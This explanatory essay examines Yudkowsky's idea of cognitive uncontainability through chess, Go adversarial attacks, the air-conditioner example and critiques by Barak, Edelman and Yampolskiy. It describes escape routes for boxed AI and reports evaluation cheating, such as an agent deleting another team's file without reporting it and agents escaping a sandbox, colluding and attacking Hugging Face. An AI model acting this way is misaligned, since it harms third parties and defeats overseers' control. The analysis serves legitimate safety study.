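# Cognitive uncontainability: Yudkowsky's argument that people cannot foresee a smarter agent's strategies

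## What Yudkowsky means by cognitive uncontainability

Cognitive uncontainability is an AI safety term for a situation in which people cannot hold all of an agent's possible strategies in their minds, and so cannot say precisely what the agent can and cannot do. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who has long argued that machines more intelligent than people could be extremely dangerous. The idea matters because people often argue that a system is safe by thinking of the ways it could do harm and then blocking each one.

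Yudkowsky (2015) set out the idea in a few paragraphs in *Cognitive uncontainability*, which he posted on 1 July 2015 and revised on 16 December. The entry appeared on Arbital, a website that its makers saw as a successor to Wikipedia. Its team had hoped to host intuitive explanations and online debate, but admitted in *What's up with Arbital?* that neither had worked, in part because too few people would spend the time to write good explanations of mathematics. The project ended in 2017, leaving a large body of writing on mathematics and on AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that people would endorse. *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* credits this work to Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Paul Christiano and others. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the team behind LessWrong, a discussion site that has long covered AI risk, worked with MIRI to move Arbital's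 public content there. LessWrong has hosted it since early 2025.

Yudkowsky's definition uses the words "agent", "strategy" and "domain" in a slightly technical way. An agent is anything that chooses actions for their expected effects, such as a person, a chess program or an AI system. Yudkowsky adds in *Standard agent properties* that an agent has a probabilistic model of the world, updates that model on what it senses, and has preferences over outcomes that can be expressed on a numerical scale. A strategy is a course of action that an agent could take towards a goal. A domain is the set of situations and options under discussion. Arbital's *Real-world domain* uses face recognition, chess and driving as examples. Each has its characteristic moves, such as turning, accelerating and braking in driving. The real world is the domain that contains all the others, and it offers many more options.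 For example, a chess player can pull funny faces to distract the opponent, and someone who needs to cross town can earn some money and pay for an Uber instead of driving.

Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain, relative to some observer, when the observer cannot imagine or search all the strategies open to the agent there. For example, a novice playing a powerful chess program cannot imagine everything it might do on the board, but can easily contain it in the larger world, knowing that it will not reach out and upset the board. Cognitive uncontainability is strong when the agent uses facts the observer lacks, so that the observer would not expect its strategy to work even after seeing it in advance, much as someone from the eleventh century would not understand a sketch of an air conditioner.

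Both forms of uncontainability depend on who is trying to predict the system and in what domain. The same chess program is a little less opaque to a grandmaster than to a novice, and even the novice can say with confidence what will not happen in the room where the game is played. Yudkowsky writes of "us", which might mean one person, a team of programmers, or humanity with all its instruments. A novice with a second chess program can check moves that they could never judge alone, though it would be a stretch to say that they then hold the strategies in mind.

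### Rich domains and logical games

How far an agent can surprise people depends partly on how rich the domain is. Yudkowsky calls a domain rich when it is both too large and irregular for people to search for all the best strategies and governed by known rules that do not let them easily exclude outcomes. Richness is also relative to the intelligence of whoever is searching.

Tic-tac-toe lies at the other end. People can play it perfectly, so even a player far more intelligent than any human can do no better than draw against someone who knows the basic strategies. A person can therefore contain any tic-tac-toe player.

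That holds for the game, but a machine that plays the game is also a physical object in a room. Yudkowsky imagines one that turns some of its transistors into a radio, escapes onto the Internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player in the face. In that case, the machine could always have acted outside the game, and its opponent had defined the domain too narrowly.

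In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky proposes treating a game's rules as the only laws of physics, to exclude strategies from outside the game from a thought experiment. In logical chess, the universe contains only the board and two players, so neither player can bribe or drug the other, or rearrange the pieces while the other looks away. When Yudkowsky wants an indisputably narrow domain, he uses logical tic-tac-toe.

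Chess fits this scheme awkwardly. Logical chess is far too large for a person to search, so it meets the first condition for richness, yet Yudkowsky says that only real-world chess is rich. Presumably he thinks logical chess fails the second condition, because its rules settle absolutely which moves can occur. Even that is arguable, since the rules don't make it easy to tell which wins a player can force. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* uses a different test, by which a problem is rich if more computing power keeps yielding better solutions. Tic-tac-toe fails because players can explore it completely. A problem with one unreachable best answer and otherwise equally bad answers also fails, and an advanced agent might do no better on it than a human. Logical chess passes, since programs that search further tend to play better.

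A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice even within the logical game of chess, so uncontainability cannot require richness in the two-condition sense. Richness is better understood as making uncontainability more likely. Yudkowsky similarly writes that richer domains "seem likely to feed into" greater uncontainability.

He also thinks that nearly everything outside a thought experiment is rich. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* defends this claim on the basis that most real things are entangled with many other real things. It lists ways to win an actual game of chess that no chess manual covers, including annoying the opponent, bribing them with candy, and sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. Entanglement alone is a weak premise, because an agent gains options only from the connections it can use. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls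 on the Moon, but the entry's notes set this example aside because an AI could not isolate any effect there that it could control.

The working version of the claim is also milder than the title. Yudkowsky proposes that people assume a probability of at least one third that a superintelligence is cognitively uncontainable, which is a serious risk but well short of proof that containment must fail. A superintelligence here is an AI system that outperforms every human at every cognitive problem. The proposal exempts systems whose options are no more complicated than those of a machine that only reports whether statements have proofs in standard set theory.

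### Four things an observer may be unable to do

People debating uncontainability often conflate four different failures. An observer may be unable to predict which option an agent will choose, to list the options, to judge a listed option, or to recognise a solution when they see it.

Failing to predict a choice is the mildest of these, and it can occur even when containment is complete. A perfect tic-tac-toe player may open in a corner, on an edge or in the centre, because all three lead to a draw if both sides play correctly. An opponent who knows the game cannot predict which opening the player will choose, but can draw against any of them. The sharp predictions in Yudkowsky's definition are about what the agent can and cannot do, which an observer may know well while having no idea what it will do next.

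A novice who has just learned the rules of chess can list all 20 of White's legal opening moves, 16 with pawns and 4 with knights. Listing White's plans is much harder, because a complete plan for just the first two moves has to name a second move for each of Black's 20 possible replies. Even if White had only 20 options for each second move, there would be 20 × 20²⁰ plans, or about 2 × 10²⁷. Cognitive uncontainability is about strategies, so the novice does not contain the program just by listing every move it could make.

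Someone who can list all of an agent's options still may not know which ones are good. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of an observer who assigns a 5% probability to each of 20 legal moves open to the chess computer Deep Blue. The observer is perfectly calibrated, because things they call 5% likely happen 5% of the time, but they need to know only the rules of chess. In his October 2008 post *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky writes that he would guess that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, will not leave his queen open to capture. He knows the guess is shaky, because there could be a reason for sacrificing the queen that he has not seen. He can list the sacrifice as a possible move, but he cannot work out its value.

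A chess player who misjudges a queen sacrifice has all the facts about the game but lacks the skill and time to work out the move's value. The rules determine the value of every move, so enough calculation would reveal it. By contrast, someone who has never heard of a relevant law of nature may never reach the answer, however much they calculate from the facts they have. This inability to recognise a solution belongs to the strong form of uncontainability and does not occur in logical chess.

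Yudkowsky's entry moves between these failures rather quickly. His "classic" reason for expecting uncontainability is Vinge's principle, that in a rich domain you cannot predict exactly what a more capable agent will do, since otherwise you could perform as well as it does. This principle is about predicting choices, while the definition is about surveying strategies. The tic-tac-toe example shows that you can be unable to predict a player's choices and still be able to survey their strategies.

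For Yudkowsky, an agent can be cognitively uncontainable without being smarter than people. It could be less competent overall and still search a part of the space of possibilities that people handle badly. Yudkowsky thinks that most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things fit this description. In a well-known one, engineers used an evolutionary algorithm, which improves designs by random variation and selection, to produce a clock circuit. The algorithm was no smarter than the engineers, but it ended up with transistors that worked as a radio.

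### From a rejection letter to a list of dangerous abilities

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, raised this worry before it had a name. He wrote in 1960 that learning machines might develop "unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers", a line that Yampolskiy (2019) uses as an epigraph in *Unpredictability of AI*. Yudkowsky's own reference point is an anecdote that the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge told in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, in a passage that *Vinge's Law* reproduces. After his story "Bookworm, Run!", Vinge had in mind a sequel about the first human with amplified intelligence. He never wrote it, but he once tried something similar and sent it to the editor John Campbell. Campbell's rejection began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

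Vinge concluded that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children, in disguise or, as a television comedy had done, senile. Yudkowsky restated the lesson as a law that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. He grants that authors can cheat by planting the means of a solution in earlier chapters, setting only puzzles that the hero can solve, or declaring that a brilliant-sounding plan will work, though many such plans fail in life. These tricks help only a little, because authors still cannot write down a plan they cannot think of. In that respect, Campbell's letter is closer to cognitive uncontainability than the principle now named after Vinge.

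Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Expected Creative Surprises* is about how well a weak chess player can predict Kasparov's next move. In *Belief in Intelligence*, posted the next day, he asked what such a player is predicting when they call Kasparov the better of two masters, given that they would guess the same moves for both. Seven years later, the Arbital entry widened the subject from the next move to everything an agent might do.

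By then the idea was part of a larger scheme. *Advanced agent properties* lists abilities that make an AI's goals a safety matter. The list is meant to connect each ability with the problem it creates, and the word "advanced" is deliberately left informal. The worked example is resistance to being switched off. A program has a reason to resist only if it knows that it is a computer with an off-switch and chooses actions by their consequences across many different domains. Developers therefore need a solution to the shutdown problem by the time a system has both abilities.

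Some thresholds on the list are absolute, such as whether a system understands that it runs on hardware. Others, including both forms of uncontainability, are relative to human abilities. According to the list, superhuman performance in a rich domain strongly implies cognitive uncontainability, by way of Vinge's principle. Human psychology counts as a rich domain, so a system that only talks to people may already be operating in one.

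A reader objects in a comment below the list that Yudkowsky shifts between discussing extremely powerful agents and intermediate systems, which are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. This distinction matters less for uncontainability, because the definition applies to a particular domain rather than to an agent's overall ability. A system that is mediocre at most things can still be uncontainable if there is even one domain where its overseers cannot survey what it might do.

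## The chess argument: predicting the result but not the moves

Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting uncontainability is Vinge's principle, and the standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in a 1997 match. To prove the principle by contradiction, suppose you are a weaker chess player than Deep Blue but can work out exactly which move it will make in every position. You could then make those moves yourself and play as well as Deep Blue, which contradicts the assumption that you are weaker. You therefore cannot predict all of its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* concludes that anyone who writes a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to foresee its exact moves unaided.

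The proof shows only that you can't predict all of Deep Blue's moves using your own abilities. You could still predict many of them. If you guessed each move correctly 90% of the time, and the guesses were independent, you would have about a 1.5% chance of getting 40 in a row. A single wrong guess can lose a game, so you could be right about most of Deep Blue's moves and still be a far weaker player. You can also be sure from the rules that Deep Blue won't move a rook diagonally, and that the game will end in a win, a loss or a draw.

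A reader of the Arbital entry points out that a person could, in principle, predict each of Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its program with pen and paper. The entry allows for something like this by limiting its claim to prediction "without machine aid". The method doesn't refute the proof, since someone who followed the program on paper would also be playing as well as Deep Blue, though very slowly. But it shows that the obstacle to predicting moves in logical chess is a shortage of time and computing power. A second copy of Deep Blue would remove that obstacle if the program made no random choices.

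Yampolskiy makes the same argument in academic form. He defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals. He argues that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

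Yampolskiy treats "cognitive uncontainability" as another name for this result, but the proof covers only one of the four failures described earlier, the failure to predict which option an agent will choose. Later in the paper he explains the term as the human mind's inability to conceive of all the strategies an advanced system could use. That is much closer to Yudkowsky's meaning, but the proof doesn't establish that people have this inability.

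Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance. He offers a rule of thumb that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. Tic-tac-toe is an exception, because the gap could be enormous and the surprises trivial. His conclusion that unpredictability will forever make perfectly safe AI impossible goes further than his proof, because unpredictable choices can be harmless, such as a perfect tic-tac-toe player's choice of opening.

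### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

The more skilled people believe a chess program to be, the less sure they are of its next move and the more sure they are that it will win. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty. In *Belief in Intelligence* he compares it to having a friend drive you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can't predict each turn, but you can predict that you will arrive. To predict that, you need to know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, plans well enough to get you there, and knows the city.

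One reader of that post found this unremarkable. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather. The reader is right that being surer of a result than of the steps towards it doesn't show superior intelligence. The passenger might be a better driver than the friend but lack a map. In chess, though, both players can see the whole board, and the weaker one can't predict the stronger one's moves because they lack the skill to work them out.

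Arbital uses an imaginary program called RandomBlue to isolate the effect of Deep Blue's skill. On every turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both programs, but you expect to do much better in a game against RandomBlue.

The following numbers are an illustration. You are playing against the machine, and it has three possible moves:

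| Move | Chance you think it gives the machine of winning | Probability you give to the machine playing it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% |
| B | 55% | 25% |
| C | 20% | 5% |

The average chance of winning, weighted by the probability of each move, is 56.75%. The machine then plays C. If your opponent is RandomBlue, your estimate of its chances falls to 20%, because it randomly picked a move you think is poor. If it is Deep Blue, your estimate rises, because the program chose C over A and B, and its search must have found something in C that you missed. If you were right that A gave it a 60% chance of winning, C should give it at least that.

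It could also be that C is as weak as you thought and A and B are even weaker. You would then have overrated A by more than 40 percentage points and B by more than 35. Underrating C alone would be a simpler mistake. According to Arbital, a very surprising move by Deep Blue should likewise usually turn out to be unexpectedly good.

The example also shows that 56.75% was the wrong estimate for Deep Blue. You gave C a 5% probability because you saw a small chance that it was better than it looked, and Deep Blue would play it only in that case. RandomBlue would play it 5% of the time whether or not it was better. A player who blunders on one move in twenty will make at least one blunder in 87% of 40-move games.

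Yudkowsky used an earlier version of this device, a randomised Kasparov, in 2008. A reader of *Expected Creative Surprises* objected that such a player would make terrible moves only if the forecaster had given them too much probability. A strong forecaster could avoid most of these moves, but a weak one can't tell a terrible move from a brilliant sacrifice and so has to give both some probability.

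### Surprising moves from weak players

The reasoning about Deep Blue depends on already knowing that it plays well, because beginners' moves surprise grandmasters too. Another reader of the 2008 post pointed out that someone whose opponent moves at random can't predict the moves either, but grows more confident of winning with each surprise.

Yudkowsky counts some agents as uncontainable even though they are less competent than people overall. Vinge's principle gives no reason to expect such an agent to win. An observer who sees only a strange move by the agent can't tell whether it is a blunder or a rare clever move. The agent's overseers face much the same practical difficulty as with a stronger agent, since they still can't survey what it might do. But unlike with a stronger agent, they also can't predict the result from its skill.

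### Ways to win a real game of chess

Deep Blue's moves were unpredictable within a logical game, where the rules are the only laws. In a game played in the real world, there are many more ways to win. Arbital's entry on rich domains lists several. A player could choose moves that suit the opponent's psychological weaknesses, try to make the opponent misremember something, drug or shoot the opponent, pay the referees, or switch pieces while nobody is looking. A machine could use its circuits as a radio to reach the Internet and build a smarter agent there. It could also get whatever winning was supposed to achieve by a different path.

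Because of these options, the setting matters more than the game. *Rich domain* sketches a spectrum that starts with logical tic-tac-toe, logical chess and logical Go. Real-world tic-tac-toe comes after all three, followed by the human brain, the Internet and the real world.

Yudkowsky's one-in-three estimate for superintelligence comes from the entry with the list, which also appears under the title *Real is rich*. He uses the number to give the vague phrase "almost all" a definite meaning, and no calculation supports it. The list makes a substantial chance plausible, but someone could cite the same list for an estimate of one in five or nine in ten.

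AI systems have since found some of these routes themselves. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, had tampered with a chess game. The closest item on the Arbital list is switching the pieces.

This kind of behaviour extends well beyond chess. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The security company Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaging over 25 scenarios. In the December 2026 results of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The margins of error are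 wide (Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%), so small differences between the best models mean little, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to dismiss for that reason.

People could have listed most of these tricks beforehand, at least in general terms. Faisal reports that Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. An experienced engineer would have thought of that risk.

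However, a test like this can count only the cheating its designers know how to recognise, so it would be poor evidence that no other kind exists. The rates also measure what agents do rather than what they could do. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable models available, and its low score doesn't mean it has fewer ways to cheat than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal writes that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Yudkowsky's list of ways to win at chess includes breaking out onto the Internet, though he imagined this happening by radio. Someone who predicted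 before the test that the agents might escape would have been right, but wouldn't have known which security flaw to fix or whom to warn.

### Unknowable actions and a certain victory

A novice playing chess against a strong program can rightly expect to lose without knowing how. In the same way, people who warn about superintelligence can consistently believe both that nobody can know what it will do and that it is certain to win, though critics sometimes call this a contradiction.

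Arbital's account of Vingean uncertainty rejects the claim that we are "epistemically helpless" about minds smarter than our own. Others have made the same point against Vinge, who thought the future would become unknowable once such minds existed. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and thought knowing its makers' values might allow much more detailed forecasts. He also quotes Michael Nielsen, who argued that people could at least use the laws of physics to rule out some possibilities.

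Still, showing that two beliefs are compatible doesn't show that both are true of AI. Even Deep Blue is a better example of unpredictable moves than of certain victory. It won the 1997 match by only 3.5 points to 2.5, according to *Chess and Informatics*, a lecture on the history of computer chess, and a sensible observer would hardly have been certain of that beforehand. The novice's confidence is reasonable because in chess the goal is known, the stronger player's superiority is proven and both sides start with equal material. Any of these conditions could be missing elsewhere.

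Predicting the result of a game requires knowing a player's goal as well as its skill. If Deep Blue's programmers had programmed it to lose, its search would have made it extremely good at losing. They knew it would try to win because they had written the criterion it used to choose moves.

People can sometimes learn a good deal about an agent without knowing its goal. In a hypothetical example from Arbital, people find a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. They could infer that its builders were highly intelligent and wanted to move electrical power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for. Similarly, we might expect an AI system to acquire energy and other useful resources. But calling that outcome a victory over people also assumes that the system's goals conflict with theirs, whereas the rules of chess guarantee that the players' goals conflict.

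### Superhuman Go programs that lose to people

A long record of wins is good evidence of superiority, but only over the kinds of opponent in the record. Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones, provides an example. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, which plays Go far better than any human. Their program won by capturing loop-shaped groups of stones that KataGo failed to defend. The attack worked even when KataGo's search made ten million passes through possible continuations before each move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, then learned the technique and beat a range of superhuman programs without computer help.

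KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness by adding positions from such attacks to the program's training, but this helped only partly. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a retrained attacker that won 65% of its games against one of the updated versions. In February 2024 the developer added positions from newer attacks. The researchers trained another attacker, which won 56% of its games against a later version that searched much more deeply. These rates were lower than those against the original program, and the extra training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work, but humans find these positions easy to play correctly.

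So an agent can be better than people at almost everything in a domain and still lose to one of them. Here the weaker side was the uncontainable one, because KataGo's search missed the danger in a plan that a human could carry out. This gives some hope of finding similar weaknesses in a more general AI system. But the researchers had an important advantage, because they could train an attacker against a fixed program that did nothing between games to protect itself, and a superintelligence might not allow its opponents so much practice.

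### Winning with fewer pieces

Chess players start with the same pieces, whereas an AI system might start with far fewer resources than the people it opposes. Games in which the stronger side gives up a piece test how much a starting disadvantage matters. In 2024 the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero played 18 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, starting each game without one of its knights. Each side had 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds for every move. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports 14 wins for the engine, 2 draws and 2 losses.

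Larger handicaps followed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge in which the engine gave up its queen for only a knight, a deficit of about six pawns by the usual count. It scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, including several international masters and a grandmaster. The organiser then gave the humans more time. The engine averaged only one to two seconds a move and used a neural network that its developer had prepared for a different handicap, playing without a rook.

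A win can therefore be predictable without equal material, even against masters. But each side started with only about three minutes, which favours a machine that needs just a second or two to find a good move. The developers had also tuned their networks for playing with missing pieces, so the results don't show what a general-purpose engine would do.

Skill also cannot make up for every handicap. A player with only a king cannot checkmate anyone, however intelligent they are. Some handicap between a missing knight and a bare king must be large enough for a given master to start winning, and chess players can find it by playing hundreds of games. Nobody has a comparable record for a contest between a superintelligence and humanity.

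## The strong form: solutions we would not recognise

Yudkowsky uses air conditioning to illustrate the strong form of cognitive uncontainability, in which the agent relies on facts the observer lacks. In one version of the example, someone asks a person from the 10th century how a person from the 20th might cool their house. The medieval observer understands the problem and has some reasonable ideas, such as building the house somewhere cooler or diverting a stream through the living room. In the other version, both people live a century later, and the 11th-century observer thinks of running cool river water over nearby surfaces.

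Now suppose the observer sees a blueprint of an air conditioner. It shows a fluid going round a closed loop of pipe. Indoors, the fluid evaporates at low pressure and takes heat from the room. A compressor then squeezes the vapour until it is hotter than the air outside, where it gives off its heat and turns back into liquid. A valve lowers the pressure, which cools the liquid, and the cycle starts again.

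To a medieval observer, an air conditioner would look like a loop of pipe with nothing cold in it. To understand it, they would need to know how pressure affects temperature, and that electricity can drive the compressor's motor. They might know that evaporation cools things, since people in hot countries had long kept water cool in porous clay jars, but that wouldn't explain why anyone would compress the vapour. Yudkowsky adds that someone who happened to imagine the exact blueprint still wouldn't expect it to cool a house.

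Yudkowsky defines the strong form in terms of causal domains, which are areas of cause and effect such as thermodynamics or electricity. A strongly uncontainable agent can think of strategies that run through a causal domain the observer can't currently model, and has the options to carry them out. An agent can meet the first condition without the second. A modern engineer stranded in the 10th century would know how an air conditioner works but would have no refrigerant, no electricity and no way to build one.

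However, the engineer could explain the missing facts, and the blueprint would then make sense. Yudkowsky leaves open whether a superintelligence might have powers that nobody could explain to us even after we had seen them work, just as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee. If it did, we would be much worse off than the medieval observer, but the blueprint example gives no evidence that it would.

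No agent can be strongly uncontainable in every domain. In logical tic-tac-toe there are no further facts to know, so even a superintelligence could not surprise us. The argument therefore has to be made separately for each domain.

### Which domains could hide such a strategy?

Human psychology is Yudkowsky's main candidate. It is complicated, much of it is unknown, and the known ways of exploiting it often came as a surprise. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), doubt that extra intelligence helps much with manipulation. They point out that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy has seen the limits of being cleverer. But a parent who gives up arguing can usually still get the toy by distracting the child or waiting until bedtime.

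Yudkowsky also argues from history. People in the 10th century could not have foreseen the strategies of people in the 20th, and he asks why ours should be the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. He writes that if we tackled most real-world problems with the full power of modern science, nobody in the 10th century could arguably have verified the best solutions. This is plausible for curing an infection or sending a message across an ocean, but less so for settling a quarrel between neighbours.

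People know some domains very well, though. Chemical reactions rearrange electrons but do not change atomic nuclei. A lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79, so even an arbitrarily intelligent chemist could not turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Yudkowsky accepts this limit, but it applies only to chemical methods. Physicists have made minute quantities of gold by knocking protons out of lead nuclei in a particle accelerator. An alchemist who had proved that chemistry could never make gold would therefore have been wrong to conclude that nobody ever would.

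The Fermi paradox offers a broader but weaker limit. The universe is old and enormous, yet we see no sign of other civilisations. If undiscovered physics allowed faster-than-light travel, more civilisations could have reached us, and their absence would be harder to explain. This is only weak evidence against faster-than-light travel, because there may be nobody else out there. It also has little bearing on what an agent could do on Earth without leaving a trace visible from another star.

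### Knowledge or intelligence?

The air conditioner is a less direct analogy for superintelligence than it first appears, because people in the 20th century had the same kind of brain as people in the 10th, plus a thousand years of accumulated experiment. Barak and Edelman similarly argue that Newton was no more intelligent than Archimedes but lived later and had more to build on. By their rough figures, the scientific revolution led to a 10,000-fold increase in economic output, even though people's brains were no better than those of hunter-gatherers.

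So the example shows that a gap in knowledge can make a strategy unrecognisable, but not that a gap in intelligence can. Yudkowsky thinks his case is stronger because both groups have equal brains. If one group of *Homo sapiens* can be uncontainable for another, he reasons, a mind that differs from ours far more should be at least as hard to contain.

That follows only if greater intelligence brings greater knowledge, and a critic can reply that much knowledge comes from slow experiments. A superintelligence would start with the same recorded knowledge as everyone else, whereas the 20th century had an extra thousand years of accumulated knowledge. Barak and Edelman note that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, could return to an earlier position and try a different move, which an agent in the real world can't do.

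How much waiting for experiments slows an agent down depends on the subject. Learning what a drug does to people over ten years takes about ten years, unless the agent can infer it some other way. A mathematician doesn't have to wait for any experiment. An agent might also discover a good deal from existing experimental results that people haven't fully understood, though nobody knows how much.

People who worry about superintelligence often cite the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas, in which small expeditions overthrew empires of millions. Francisco Pizarro had fewer than 200 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Here, too, neither side was more intelligent, but the Spanish had steel, guns and horses. Disease and a recent civil war had also weakened the Incas. Hernán Cortés had many thousands of local allies who wanted to be rid of the Aztecs. The Aztecs still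 drove him out of their capital in 1520, inflicting heavy losses, and he took it the following year, after smallpox had killed much of the population.

The Spanish conquests are better evidence that a small force can exploit a divided society than that it can win by methods its opponents would not recognise. Any Inca noble could have understood the strategy of taking a ruler hostage, and smallpox was not a strategy, since the Spanish didn't know what caused it.

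### Chaos and long-term plans

Some predictions are impossible for any agent, however intelligent. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, uses pinball as an example. Each time the ball hits one of the round bumpers, uncertainty about its position grows by a factor of about five. After 12 bounces, the uncertainty has grown by a factor of about 240 million, so an error the size of an atom has become as large as a bumper. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely, if that were possible, would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

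Chaos limits prediction, but control often requires much less of it. A player who can nudge the ball after every bounce has to predict only the next one. An air conditioner cools a room even though nobody could calculate the paths of the molecules inside it, because it works whichever paths they take. Chaos therefore rules out plans that need a precise long-range forecast, but an agent can look for plans that don't need one.

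Barak and Edelman think chaos nevertheless makes intelligence much less useful for long-term strategy. Sophisticated weather models easily beat simple ones a few days ahead, but the advantage disappears as the forecast gets longer. Barak and Edelman expect the same in business and politics, where outcomes depend on many people who are hard to predict. They imagine two companies, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and doubt that the first would have a large advantage.

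Their evidence includes army entrance tests taken by Swedish men. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above, despite earning three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if raw intelligence gave people an advantage in long-term strategy, leaders should come from the very top of the range.

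These scores compare people only with other people, so we can't learn much from them about an agent far outside the human range. A reader of the essay also objected that an AI system needs only one long-term strategy that gives it a significant advantage, whereas the title implies that every such strategy would fail.

Barak and Edelman's argument has a more basic problem when applied to the strong form, because they count designing a bridge or writing software as short-term work and expect AI to surpass people at much of it. Designing an air conditioner would also count. Their argument gives some reason to doubt that an AI could secretly steer a country for twenty years, but no reason to doubt that it could invent a device we wouldn't understand.

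### Recognising what someone else has found

Failing to invent a solution is different from failing to recognise it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work by hand, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that checking is often easier than inventing, which would mean that people could judge many ideas they could never have had. Barak and Edelman make the same argument about quantum mechanics, which took thousands of years to discover but which undergraduates now learn.

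Chess provides an experimental test. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach AlphaZero's ideas to four of the world's best grandmasters. They searched the program's internal representations for patterns associated with particular plans, and kept only those that contained something absent from human games and that they could teach to another AI program. They turned these into puzzles. In one, most players would capture on the edge of the board with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to the back rank to regroup on the other side.

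The grandmasters tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried again. All four improved at finding its moves, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans.

The sample of four players is small, but a bigger limitation is that Schut and colleagues discarded any idea they couldn't teach to another program. The study therefore shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, but not how many. Chess is also a favourable case because the grandmasters already knew all the rules, unlike someone trying to understand an air conditioner without knowing about pressure.

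Barak and Edelman themselves describe a kind of plan that would be hard to check. A chess program might sacrifice its queen because it has an answer to every reply, and to every reply after that. The only explanation might be an enormous tree of moves, and a company whose AI proposed such a strategy would have to trust the AI blindly. Barak and Edelman think these strategies would rarely be much use outside games, so the disagreement is again about how much long-term planning can achieve.

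Checking is easiest when people have settled in advance what counts as a solution. Anyone who multiplies 83 by 97, for example, knows what would make an answer correct. The medieval observer's best test of an air conditioner would be to switch it on, but it would be unsafe to test a potentially dangerous plan by carrying it out.

### A machine that only proves theorems

Yudkowsky explored how far people could limit a machine's options in an unfinished dialogue between Alice and Bob. Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions, sealed in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link to Earth. Bob replies that currents in its transistors give off radio waves, which it might learn to use. Alice puts the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. Bob says it could manipulate the person reading its answers. Alice then decides not to tell it about humans,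 but Bob thinks it could deduce a great deal from its own code.

Alice then limits the answers to a few bits and controls when they arrive, since the timing could also carry a message. She would ask only which of two policies is better for the world. Bob still objects that a system with the wrong goals could use even that answer to steer the future towards a hostile AI.

Alice's last design is the Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle, named after the standard axioms of set theory. People choose the theorems in advance. The machine sends its proofs to a checker, which outputs a single 1 or 0 before thermite destroys it. Bob agrees that this might work but says it is now useless. Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and Bob asks how that would save the world. He thinks the machine would have advanced his own field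 by perhaps a month, since most of the work is deciding what to prove. When Alice suggests letting it propose theorems as well, he objects that this would again give it many ways to influence people.

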